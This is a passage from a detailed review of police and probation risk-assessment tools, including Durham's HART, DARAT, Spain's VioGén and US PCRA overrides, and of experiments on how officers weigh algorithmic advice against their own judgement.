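Only five of the detectives' 60 names were also on the formula's list. The other 55 may have been poor choices, or they may have included people the formula could not find. Ratcliffe and Kikuchi acknowledge that a gang leader who gives orders and avoids arrest would score low. They suggest starting with the formula's list and then adjusting it with intelligence. The study supports using the formula's list as a transparent way to find people with serious arrest records, but it doesn't show that investigating them would prevent more violence.

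### Custody officers and HART

Durham Constabulary made a fairer comparison by asking officers and a model to forecast the same events for the same people. The model was the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which the force built with the University of Cambridge. It was meant to help custody officers decide after an arrest whether to charge people, release them on bail or divert them from prosecution. Urwin (2016), who was the force's head of criminal justice, describes how it worked in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*.

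HART put each arrested person into one of three groups, according to what it forecast for the next two years:

- High risk meant a new serious offence, such as murder, wounding, robbery, a sexual offence or a firearms offence.
- Moderate risk meant a new offence, but not a serious one.
- Low risk meant no new offence.

HART was a random forest, a collection of 509 decision trees that each forecast a person's risk group. It was built from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, and it put each person in the group predicted by the most trees. It used 34 facts about the person, including age, criminal history, postcode and the number of intelligence reports. Durham considered it much worse to rate a future serious offender as low risk than to overrate the risk of a harmless person, so the designers made the model favour higher ratings.

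Urwin tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013, which the designers had not used to build it. The table shows what happened to the people in each group.

| Forecast | Share of all events | Serious offence | Other offence only | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18% | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| Moderate | 51% | 10% | 64% | 27% |
| Low | 31% | 2% | 19% | 79% |

People in the high group were about 14 times as likely as those in the low group to commit a serious offence, but two-thirds of the high group did not commit one. HART put 63% of people in the right group, down from an estimated 69% when the designers built it. Of the people who went on to commit a serious offence, it put 53% in the high group, down from 73%. Recorded violence and sexual offences were rising in Durham at the time, which may explain part of the fall.

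Urwin stresses that only 2% of low-risk forecasts ended in a serious offence, and concludes that the force could be 98% sure of avoiding the worst error. But 88% of the people in the test committed no serious offence, so much of that 98% comes from the base rate. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that high-risk forecasts were accurate 88% of the time. That figure counts any new offence, even a minor one. The forecasts were accurate 34% of the time by HART's own definition.

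For seven weeks in autumn 2016, custody officers made their own forecasts without seeing HART's. For each adult, they predicted whether the person would be arrested again within two years and whether any of the offences would be serious. The officers' forecasts and HART's put the person in the same group in 56% of 888 cases. If both sets of ratings had been assigned at random in the same proportions, they would still have matched about 45% of the time.

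HART and the officers disagreed most about who was high risk. HART rated 134 people as high risk and the officers rated 57, but only 14 people were in both groups. Officers put 64% of people in the moderate group. Urwin suggests that they were avoiding both extremes, since a rating that was too low could hurt a future victim and one that was too high could hurt the suspect. She did not test whose ratings were more accurate, because the two-year forecast period had not yet ended.

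The first results on accuracy came more than five years later. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports a preliminary analysis by Geoffrey Barnes, the Cambridge researcher who had built HART with the force. The analysis covered people in custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%. HART's low-risk ratings were right 79% of the time, compared with 67% for officers' low-risk ratings.

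Thompson also writes that HART correctly identified as high risk 89.8% of those who returned to custody for a serious offence, and that officers identified 81.2%. The figures are very unlikely to measure this, because officers in Urwin's sample rated only 6% of people as high risk. If about 12% committed a serious offence, as in 2013, officers could have identified at most about half of them, even if all their high-risk ratings were correct. The percentages may describe some other measure of accuracy.

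A lead of 1.6 percentage points is small, and Thompson gives no sample size, so readers can't judge whether it could be due to chance. Neither side did very well, since rating every person in the 2013 data as moderate risk would have been right 48% of the time.

### What became of HART

HART affected real decisions. Durham police used it to assess 12,200 people more than 22,000 times between 2016 and 2021, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*. Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, compares HART's accuracy to flipping a coin. The comparison is unfair because HART's forecast has three possible answers rather than two, but Fair Trials' other objections are stronger.

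People in the moderate group could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme, and avoid prosecution if they completed it, but people in the high group could not. About 3,300 assessments put someone in the high group. If those forecasts were as accurate as in 2013, about two-thirds were for people who would not commit a serious offence within two years. The designers' "cautious" errors could therefore deny someone the chance to avoid a criminal record. Fair Trials also criticises the force for feeding HART commercial postcode profiles with labels such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope".

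Thompson says the force stopped using HART in September 2020, while Fair Trials says the force used it until 2021. Both report the force's explanation that continuing to refine the model and meet the ethical and legal requirements took too many resources. The force did not say that officers had proved just as good, but a model that needs constant upkeep is hard to justify if it outperforms them by less than two percentage points.

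### Grading domestic abuse

After a domestic abuse call, officers in much of the UK complete the DASH questionnaire with the victim and grade the risk as standard, medium or high. The grade affects who gets specialist support and whose case goes to a multi-agency risk assessment conference (MARAC). Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, report that officers' predictions based on DASH have performed poorly, and that Turner and colleagues (2019) found them not much better than chance.

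DASH was designed to structure a conversation about known dangers and help plan for the victim's safety, so it can still be useful despite its poor forecasting record. But officers are using it as a forecast when a grade of "standard" means little or no follow-up.

Hampshire and Thames Valley Police have developed a possible alternative, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool (DARAT). Like HART, it began as a random forest with three groups. It forecasts one of three outcomes for the next year: no domestic offending, some offending, or an offence that causes or threatens serious harm. The developers used incidents from March 2017 to March 2020 and followed each for a year. By DARAT's definitions, DASH grades were right in 47% of cases. The first version of DARAT was right in about 67% and was nearly three times as sensitive to the most harmful outcomes.

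That would be a large improvement, and much larger than HART's, but the comparison is skewed in DARAT's favour. DASH grades do not refer to a fixed period or a precise outcome, so the officers who gave them were not trying to forecast what the developers later measured. The forces also do not report the sensitivity or specificity of either method. If DASH identified 10% of future serious cases, for example, a tool nearly three times as sensitive would still miss more than 70%.

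Successful protection can also make a correct high grade look wrong, by preventing the harm. The forces list this among DARAT's risks. They had not yet examined the effect, but expect it to be small because so many serious cases still occurred and so little is known about what prevents domestic abuse.

DARAT partly depends on officers, because its inputs include DASH answers. If an officer rushes the questionnaire, or the victim is too frightened to answer with her partner in the next room, the model's inputs will lack that information too.

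The forces said that DARAT was still in development, that it would undergo bias checks and further testing before any trial, and that officers were not using it to make decisions. The accuracy figures come from the developers. Kent and colleagues warn that published estimates tend to be inflated when an author has a financial interest in a tool, and they recommend independent evaluation before a force uses one. Two of those colleagues, Lewis Prescott-Mayling and Tori Olphin, led the work on DARAT. Kent and colleagues' paper does not assess DARAT because it excludes tools in which its authors have an interest.

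### Marking officers by police records

These comparisons make it hard to believe that experienced officers simply know where crime happens and who commits it. They also fit the wider research on Meehl's question. Kent and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of 31 studies that directly compared risk tools with unstructured judgement, and say that the tools were generally more accurate. But the police comparisons probably exaggerate the gap, because researchers measured accuracy against the same kind of records that the statistical methods used.

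This matters more for people than for places. Macbeth notes that police in Northern Ireland identified an offender in only about a quarter of crimes, and in about 10% of burglaries. A list of the most prolific suspects is therefore partly a list of the people police catch most easily. If an officer names a burglar who has never been caught, the choice is counted as an error, but a formula with no data on him isn't penalised for leaving him out.

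A person recorded as a serious offender may not have committed a serious offence. Urwin examined three people whom HART had rated as low risk but whom her test counted as serious offenders. Police had arrested one for rape and another for sexual offences involving a child, but took no further action in either case. The third went to trial for arson and grievous bodily harm and was acquitted. Some of these people may have done what police suspected, but because the test counted arrests, it could not show whether the forecast or the arrest was wrong.

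Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing outcomes that are harder to miss. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, by Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of a Chicago programme that offered men a job and therapy. People referred some of the 2,456 men and an algorithm referred others. The researchers counted how often the men became victims of shootings and homicides. The comparison group had 11 such incidents per 100 men over 20 months, and both methods of referral found men at very high risk. The people making referrals weren't police officers deciding on tasking, but a force could use the same outcome to compare its own lists.

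### When the officer and the model disagree

Even if a model is more accurate than officers on average, it may be right only slightly more often than they are when the two disagree. Durham's figures allow a rough calculation, if HART and the officers agreed as often throughout the study as they did in Urwin's seven weeks. In every 1,000 cases, they would agree on 562 and disagree on 438. HART would be right in 538 cases and the officers in 522. When they agreed, they would be right or wrong together, so HART would be right in only 16 more of the 438 disagreements than the officers, and both would be wrong in some of them.

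This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which Durham did not. It also groups officers' hunches with disagreements based on facts that HART lacked. HART used only Durham's records, and Urwin found that national police systems held more intelligence or criminal history on some people.

HART's confidence also varied between people it gave the same rating. For the suspect later acquitted of arson, 198 of its trees voted for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high. For another person rated low risk, the counts were 454, 37 and 18. The first forecast gave an officer much weaker grounds for abandoning a contrary view, but an officer who saw only the word "low" would have no way of knowing that.

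None of these comparisons measured how well officers decide after seeing a forecast, which is how forces use forecasts. Combining officers' judgement with forecasts could work better or worse than using either alone, depending on which forecasts officers overrule.

In Urwin's sample, HART alone rated 120 people as high risk, and officers alone rated 43. Durham had the data to compare how many in each group went on to commit a serious offence, which would show whose high-risk ratings were more often correct when the other disagreed. According to the BBC, the force also planned a more direct test, in which officers would see HART's forecast only in some randomly chosen cases. The results Thompson reports compare officers with HART, but do not show whether seeing its forecasts improved officers' decisions.

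## Experiments on how professionals take algorithmic advice

Durham's plan to show officers HART's forecast in some randomly chosen cases would have been a controlled experiment. When advice is shown at random, a consistent difference between decisions made with and without it is probably due to the advice. Other researchers have run similar experiments using vignettes, which are short invented cases.

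Experiments on how professionals take algorithmic advice have mostly tested for two mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice that fits what one already believes and discount advice that doesn't. If a harmless man is on a risk list, an officer with automation bias visits him because he is listed, while an officer with selective adherence visits him only if the officer already suspected him.

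### Dutch officers and escape routes

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) describes a 2021 online survey that presented 124 Dutch police officers with three crimes: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, the officers chose between two locations to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of the locations.

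The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which location police would normally favour. For the cash-machine robbery it was the one near the motorway, because such robbers usually get away in fast cars. The researchers randomised which of the two locations the system recommended and whether it gave a reason. The reason for the motorway location was that robbers often flee that way, and for the other that it would stop them escaping into the next town.

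Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Some did not finish all three cases, which left 294 responses.

| Average trust | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Advice went against officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Participants trusted matching advice more, by 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), or about a third of a standard deviation. Giving a reason raised trust by 0.13 points, but the interval ran from −0.13 to 0.40, so the true effect could be zero or about as large as that of matching.

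Officers trusted advice more when it confirmed what they already thought, but even advice that contradicted their views scored above the midpoint of 4 for trust. Selten and colleagues' conclusion that officers trust only confirming advice is therefore too strong. The difference in trust also implies only a very small difference in behaviour. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but in the researchers' fitted model, the gap in average trust corresponds to following the advice about 59% of the time instead of 57%.

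Officers who appeared to follow the advice may also have picked the same location without it. The experiment included a group who chose without a recommendation, and comparison with this group could have shown how many choices the advice changed. The researchers left the group out of the analysis because it could not test their hypotheses about trust.

It is also unclear whether the officers made a mistake. Neither location was correct, so the study measured trust rather than accuracy. If robbers do prefer the motorway, an officer should be a little more doubtful of a system that points elsewhere. The officers were mistaken only if they discounted surprising advice more than their own knowledge justified.

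### Advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence does more harm when the prior belief is a prejudice. Selten and colleagues compare their results with experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who asked people to judge teachers. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert that contradicted other evidence about a teacher's performance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign of automation bias. But participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

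When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the study with Dutch civil servants, they found neither bias. The repeat took place shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, so the officials may have been unusually alert to discrimination. The evidence for selective adherence is therefore weaker for officials than for citizens.

If police do behave like the citizens in that experiment, they will be poor at correcting a biased tool. They would question a high score for someone who doesn't look like their idea of an offender and accept one for someone who does, so the errors they missed would be those that match their own prejudices.

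### Why the two biases need opposite remedies

Suppose two officers each disagree with a tool in 100 cases, and the tool is right in 60 of them. An officer who always gives way is right 60 times, while one who never does is right 40 times. The first needs encouragement to question the tool, and the second to give its advice more weight.

A rule requiring written reasons for every override would make both officers defer to the tool more often. That would help the stubborn officer but make the compliant one even less likely to catch any of the tool's 40 mistakes. A warning that the tool is often wrong would have the opposite effect. If some measure made both officers defer in a random half of the cases, each would be right 50 times, which is more often than the stubborn officer is now but less often than the compliant one.

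To improve decisions, a remedy therefore has to change the cases in which people defer to the tool, not just how often they agree with it. An experiment can detect this only if its cases have known correct answers.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, and this one had right answers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had already done the relevant task. Those applying to "employers" had added up numbers, and those applying to "bankers" had decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they chose well.

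About a third of the participants received no advice. Another third received grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest received grades from a "fair" model that did not. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

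Most participants would have earned more by always following either model than by making their own choices, but they gave the advice little weight. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the grades. They earned no more than people without advice, and they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one.

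The generic model, which discriminated strongly in favour of men, still changed who got chosen. Participants without advice somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model participants favoured men instead. So a tool can have little influence on each decision and still shift the overall pattern. In policing, a score that changes only one selection in 20 could gradually alter who is on a caseload, without any officer feeling that the score had made the decision.

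The results only partly support Gaudeul and colleagues' further conclusion that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own discriminatory preferences. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair model, the generic model or no model. The fair advice didn't make people more prejudiced or stop them acting on their prejudices. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the experiment does support this.

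People may follow biased advice more closely when they have no strong view of their own. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment at the University of Washington in which participants picked three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and participants' choices mirrored the racial bias in the AI's suggestions. Police face a similar choice when several people have almost the same record and a scheme has room for only one more. A biased score might have the most influence in such cases.

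### Saying one thing and doing another

The officers who called predictive tools obvious or biased in interviews may use them more than their comments suggest. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in law enforcement or legal work. They asked respondents for their opinions of algorithms and measured how much advice from different sources affected decisions in specific cases.

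Respondents said they were sceptical of algorithms, but they used algorithmic advice. When forecasting whether someone would reoffend, they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from their peers or an experienced judge. When deciding on warrants based on facial recognition, they relied on the algorithm more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. In sentencing, they gave an algorithm's advice as much weight as a judge's, but less than a prosecutor's or an experienced probation officer's.

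This casts some doubt on the Dutch results, which mainly concern officers' stated trust. Kennedy and colleagues note that earlier research found surprisingly little correlation between people's stated trust in a computer system and their use of it. But their sample mixes police with lawyers, paralegals and judges, and how much people use advice doesn't show whether they use it well. Giving an algorithm more weight than an anonymous informant could be sensible.

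A military experiment came closer to measuring how well people use algorithmic advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer, so the researchers could see who did. Compared with 702 members of the public from nine countries, the cadets were less likely to rely too much on the algorithm and less likely to distrust it without good reason.

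The researchers think military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from a selective institution and had not been randomly assigned to training. The result is a reason to test training for police, but it is not yet evidence that the training would work.

### Giving reasons

Explanations are the remedy researchers have studied most. In theory, an officer who can see why a tool made a recommendation will notice when the reason is bad. Selten and colleagues cite one study in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes, and another in which they led people to follow incorrect advice.

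A Dutch experiment on choosing patrol areas found no improvement in decisions when an AI assistant's choices came with explanations. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, recruited 12 retired police officers, most of whom had held senior positions, and 180 people with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a hotspot. They then saw the AI assistant's choice and made a final decision. Some saw only the choice, while others also got an explanation in text, pictures or both.

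Among the retired officers, those who saw text and pictures together reported the most trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others, but they did not make better decisions. There were only 12 officers across four conditions, so the difference in trust could easily be due to chance. The result for decisions was similar in the larger group of lay people, who found some of the explanations useful, but no type of explanation made them better at telling good advice from bad.

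The retired officers picked the right hotspot in only about four of the eight rounds, and the lay people in about three. The researchers had decided in advance which sources would be right in each round. Always following the AI would have given four right answers, and always following the notes would have given five. Participants had both sources but did no better than they could have done by following the notes alone.

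Some explanations made people check the AI's advice less. Twelve of the lay participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they went along with the AI because working out whether its advice was right took too much effort. A new constable facing an unfamiliar dashboard might do the same.

Members of the public seem easier to reassure than professionals. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that explanations of any kind raised citizens' trust in recommendations from a police system. This may be good for public relations, but if any explanation raises trust, it will raise trust in a poor recommendation as much as in a good one.

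Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that whether explanations help depends on the person, the task and the organisation. They say an explanation should ideally help the user decide whether to follow the advice, reject it or check it against something else. The reasons given in the escape-route experiment were hard to use this way, because "robbers often flee via the motorway" sounds plausible whether or not these robbers did. A list of the crimes behind a score would be more useful, because an officer could look them up and find that one was someone else's.

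### Judging first

Asking officers to record their own view before they see a score should make them less likely to agree with it by default. Mehrotra and colleagues describe research by Buçinca and others on "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before accepting advice, such as asking them to decide first. Combining these features with explanations helped people match their trust to the quality of the advice, although they still did not engage much with the explanations.

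The patrol experiment shows why this may not be enough. All participants chose a hotspot before seeing the AI's choice, and half the retired officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning first and then looked at the recommendation. The researchers concluded that the officers used the AI to confirm their professional intuition. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show whether choosing first improved decisions or just committed people to their original answer.

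Making a judgement before seeing the algorithm's advice is therefore a more obvious remedy for automation bias than for selective adherence. Even if it changed no decisions, it would give a police force a record of initial judgements, which the West Midlands trial lacked.

### Showing uncertainty

In principle, showing a confidence level with each piece of algorithmic advice lets people rely more on the advice that is more likely to be right. The explanations in the patrol experiment included a confidence percentage and mentioned information the system might lack. They did not improve decisions, though the experiment did not test the percentage separately.

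*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight. The results suggest this was mainly because they were overconfident about their own information, and less because they underrated the AI. When the AI showed high confidence, people put less effort into checking but still didn't use its prediction properly.

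The best arrangement in that experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the work this way. A police force could adopt part of the idea by having officers spend more of their reading time on uncertain cases. But officers should still check the confident ones quickly for facts the model lacks, such as a prison sentence.

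### Requiring a written justification

None of these experiments compared people who had to justify a decision in writing with people who did not, so they do not show whether justification improves accuracy. West Yorkshire asks officers for a reason whether or not they agree with the score. This avoids favouring agreement, but officers can still write a standard sentence without thinking.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study, participants asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Asking staff to record reasons for their decisions would not help much if they write what they believe their managers want.

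Feedback alone may not be enough either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of use. Officers usually get less help, since the outcome of a decision may not be known for a year or more.

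### What a vignette leaves out

An offender manager weighs one person against about 20 others, while a vignette normally presents one decision at a time. A manager who accepts a high score for one person has less time for the rest, and may reject good advice simply because they have no time left that week. Researchers who run an experiment without a caseload can mistake this for distrust of the tool.

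The survey experiments also leave out teamwork and blame. Selten and colleagues point out that police often work in small teams and under pressure to decide quickly. A team member who knows the person being scored can correct a bad score, but a commander can also insist on following it. Survey participants face no blame for a wrong decision because the cases are invented. The fear of blame that Marciniak's chief inspector described would probably make real officers follow high scores more often than participants do.

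Repeated contact with the same offender could have the opposite effect. The notes in the patrol experiment gave participants a few sentences of someone else's experience, whereas an offender manager may have visited the same person every week for a year. That manager has better grounds for rejecting a score, but is also more attached to their own opinion. Neither effect would fully appear in an experiment where officers judge a case they first saw two minutes earlier.

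How long people have used a system may matter most. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Three vignettes cannot build that kind of confidence. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, argues that people's ability to spot errors declines as they get used to helpful outputs, especially if questioning them seems more trouble than it is worth. Officers who resist a new tool in its first month might therefore accept it too readily after two good years, and a one-off experiment would miss the change. Researchers can follow the same staff for longer by using records of real overrides.

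These experiments also provide little evidence about people the tool does not mention. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. Participants in the escape-route, patrol and hiring experiments received advice about every case, so the experiments could detect only errors of commission. In tasking, most people and places never reach the top of a list. To test for errors of omission, researchers would have to leave some dangerous cases off the list and see whether officers looked for them.

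## What override records show

An override is a professional's recorded decision to depart from the level or action that a tool indicates. Some systems store both the tool's output and the professional's final decision, so researchers can study thousands of real cases, decided by people who had full caseloads and could face consequences for a mistake. Most of the findings come from victim protection, probation and child protection rather than tasking.

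### Spain's VioGén

Spanish police use the VioGén system to grade the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The Interior Ministry launched it in July 2007, and by January 2025 officers had made more than seven million assessments, covering about 831,500 women. The current rules are in the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025*.

When police learn of an offence, the officer handling the case fills in a questionnaire about the violence, the aggressor, the victim, any children and other aggravating circumstances, marking each risk indicator as yes, no or not known. The officer should also check the victim's account against other sources, such as witnesses, relatives and documents. According to Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the system multiplies each answer by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The ministry says the system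 uses no machine learning and that its cut-offs do not shift with use.

The total determines the grade, and each grade brings protective measures that police must apply at once. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes an earlier version in which, for example, officers discreetly checked on the woman from time to time at the lowest grades and gave her an alarm button at the highest.

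Spain introduced the VioGén-2 software in October 2024, and its protocol took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The protocol abolished the lowest of the five old grades, "unappreciated" risk. The ministry acknowledged that the name did not match later events, because some women given that grade suffered serious attacks. The table shows the four remaining grades, with case numbers from the Interior Ministry's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

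| Grade | Active cases, 31 October 2025 | Routine reassessment due within |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,006 | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | 14,753 | 30 days |
| High | 988 | 7 days |
| Extreme | 23 | 72 hours |

Officers can raise a grade if they have evidence that the questionnaire does not cover, but they cannot lower one. An officer who thinks a grade is too high has to wait for a reassessment, which uses a second questionnaire. Officers have more freedom at the end of a case, when they can stop monitoring if the risk is low, no court measures are in force, and they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent.

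### Why the 95% figure is hard to interpret

The best-known statistic about VioGén is that officers leave the grade unchanged in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch traces it to a 2014 study. Officials were still giving about the same figure ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. If they were relying on the 2014 study, the figure predates major revisions of the protocol in 2019 and 2025 and should not be used to describe how officers treat VioGén-2.

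Eticas argues that the system in effect decides what protection each woman gets, because officers so rarely change the grade. The ministry says the officer makes the final decision, whether or not it agrees with the system, using the available information and their own knowledge and experience. This describes officers' formal authority, which lets them change the grade in only one direction, but it doesn't answer a criticism about what they do in practice.

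But the 95% figure doesn't prove the criticism either, because it combines officers who reached the same view independently, officers who never thought about it, and officers who considered the grade too high but had no power to lower it. It also leaves out the judgement officers exercise before the grade appears. An officer who is worried about a woman can mark a doubtful indicator as "yes" instead of "not known", which may produce the grade the officer wanted. The rules let officers redo the first questionnaire as often as necessary for up to 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the case file sent to the court. This is a sensible way to reduce unknown answers, but it also lets an officer disagree with the first result without recording an override.

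Officers may also have a practical reason not to raise a grade. A higher grade commits the police to more work, because the measures that come with it are compulsory. If the officers on the case cannot provide them, they must tell whoever controls the resources and record the problem in the system.

The Star reports that a judicial review examined 98 homicides of women whom police had assessed, and that 55 of the women had been graded at negligible or low risk. These deaths are the most serious reason to worry about deference, but they do not show how often an officer had grounds to raise the grade and failed to. Finding that out would require examining what each officer knew at the time. Some deaths at the lower grades are also expected, because most women have those grades. About 85% of active cases are graded low now. If about the same share of women were in the lowest two grades then,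 a woman with a higher grade was roughly four times as likely to be among the 98. This rough estimate suggests that the grades helped identify women at higher risk, even though more than half of those who died had been given one of the lowest two grades.

Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist who has long run VioGén, told Australia's ABC News that the technology needed to keep improving and that all the institutions involved had to get better at dealing with risk that changes over time. An officer's observations should be most useful for detecting such changes, since a questionnaire completed last month does not cover what the man has done since.

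### Overrides by American probation officers

United States federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which gives a person 0 to 18 points based on 15 factors, including criminal history, employment, drug use and attitudes to supervision. The points place the person in one of four risk levels, from low to high. An officer who disagrees can ask to raise or lower the level, and a supervisor must approve the request.

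*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) draws on the records of 58,524 people assessed in 2012 and 2013. Officers overrode the risk level in 9.4% of cases, and only 2% of those overrides lowered it. They changed the level for 77% of people convicted of sex offences, compared with 12% for firearms offences, 11% for violence and 5% for drug offences.

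People whom officers moved to a higher risk level did not go on to offend more than others with the same original level. We would expect them to have offended more if officers had noticed dangers that the tool missed. The table shows the share of each group arrested for a new offence within a year.

| Original level | Level unchanged | Raised to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
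| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | n/a |

Arrests for violent offences followed the same pattern. Downward overrides were too rare to judge, since the largest group contained only 62 people.

Alternatively, the extra supervision may have reduced offending. People raised from low to high averaged 3.1 contacts a month with their officer or others who knew them, compared with 1.1 for those who stayed at low. But supervision could explain the table only if it reduced offending in all three groups to almost exactly the rate of the people whose level did not change, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

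*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) reached the same conclusion with a larger sample of 259,571 people, probably including most of those in the first study. It found an override rate of 10.6% and measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who does not, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

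| AUC among people with an override | Original level | Officer's level |
|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Sex-offence policy | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Officer's own discretion | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Much of the loss in accuracy came from a policy rather than from officers' individual judgement. The rules allowed officers to put people convicted of sex offences at the highest level while they investigated further, and nearly all overrides under this policy did so. Once almost everyone in a group has the same level, the level can no longer distinguish between them. The courts have since told officers to finish the investigation before assigning a level. Accuracy also fell when officers used their own discretion, but by much less.

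Cohen and colleagues reject the idea that better supervision concealed the officers' success, because the overall rearrest rate among people with overrides was 15% whether one sorted them by original or adjusted level. This argument fails because both calculations count the same people and the same arrests, so the overall rate would be identical however well supervision worked. The close match within each level in the earlier study is better evidence for their view.

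Officers' written reasons help explain why their discretion did not improve the predictions. The most common reason was drug or alcohol problems, and others included criminal history and employment, all of which the PCRA already counts. Officers may have thought the tool gave these factors too little weight, but the arrest figures don't support that view. Other overrides mentioned electronic monitoring or unpaid fines. Those officers may have agreed with the forecast but changed the risk level to get more time for a demanding case.

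### The Level of Service tools

Officers in Canada make similar changes to the results of the Level of Service tools, a widely used family of risk and needs questionnaires. *Betting Against the Odds*, a recent paper on their use with adults, traces the override to a 1990 proposal to add professional judgement to an existing statistical tool. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* covered 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers overrode the tool in 15.4% of cases and raised the risk level in 94.1% of those. Their use of overrides varied with the person's gender, race and offence.

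None of the studies in Cohen and colleagues' 2020 review found that overrides improved prediction. Excessive caution by officers does not seem to be the only reason, because accuracy also fell in one of them, a Canadian study by Guay and Parent, where 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level. In another, of 11,008 young people in Ohio, officers overrode 7% of levels and the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant.

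Cohen and colleagues still advise against banning overrides. If overrides were banned, officers might ignore the risk level or adjust the inputs, as other probation staff have done. The researchers also report that designers of such tools suggest overriding no more than 10% of assessments, or perhaps only 2 or 3%.

### When the screen displayed the wrong score

Probation records show what happened when officers disagreed with a tool that was working properly. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault in a tool let researchers study what staff did when it was wrong.

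The county's child-protection hotline receives reports of possible abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about everyone involved. When the part of the score that predicts a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so some families' scores had been calculated as if parts of their history did not exist.

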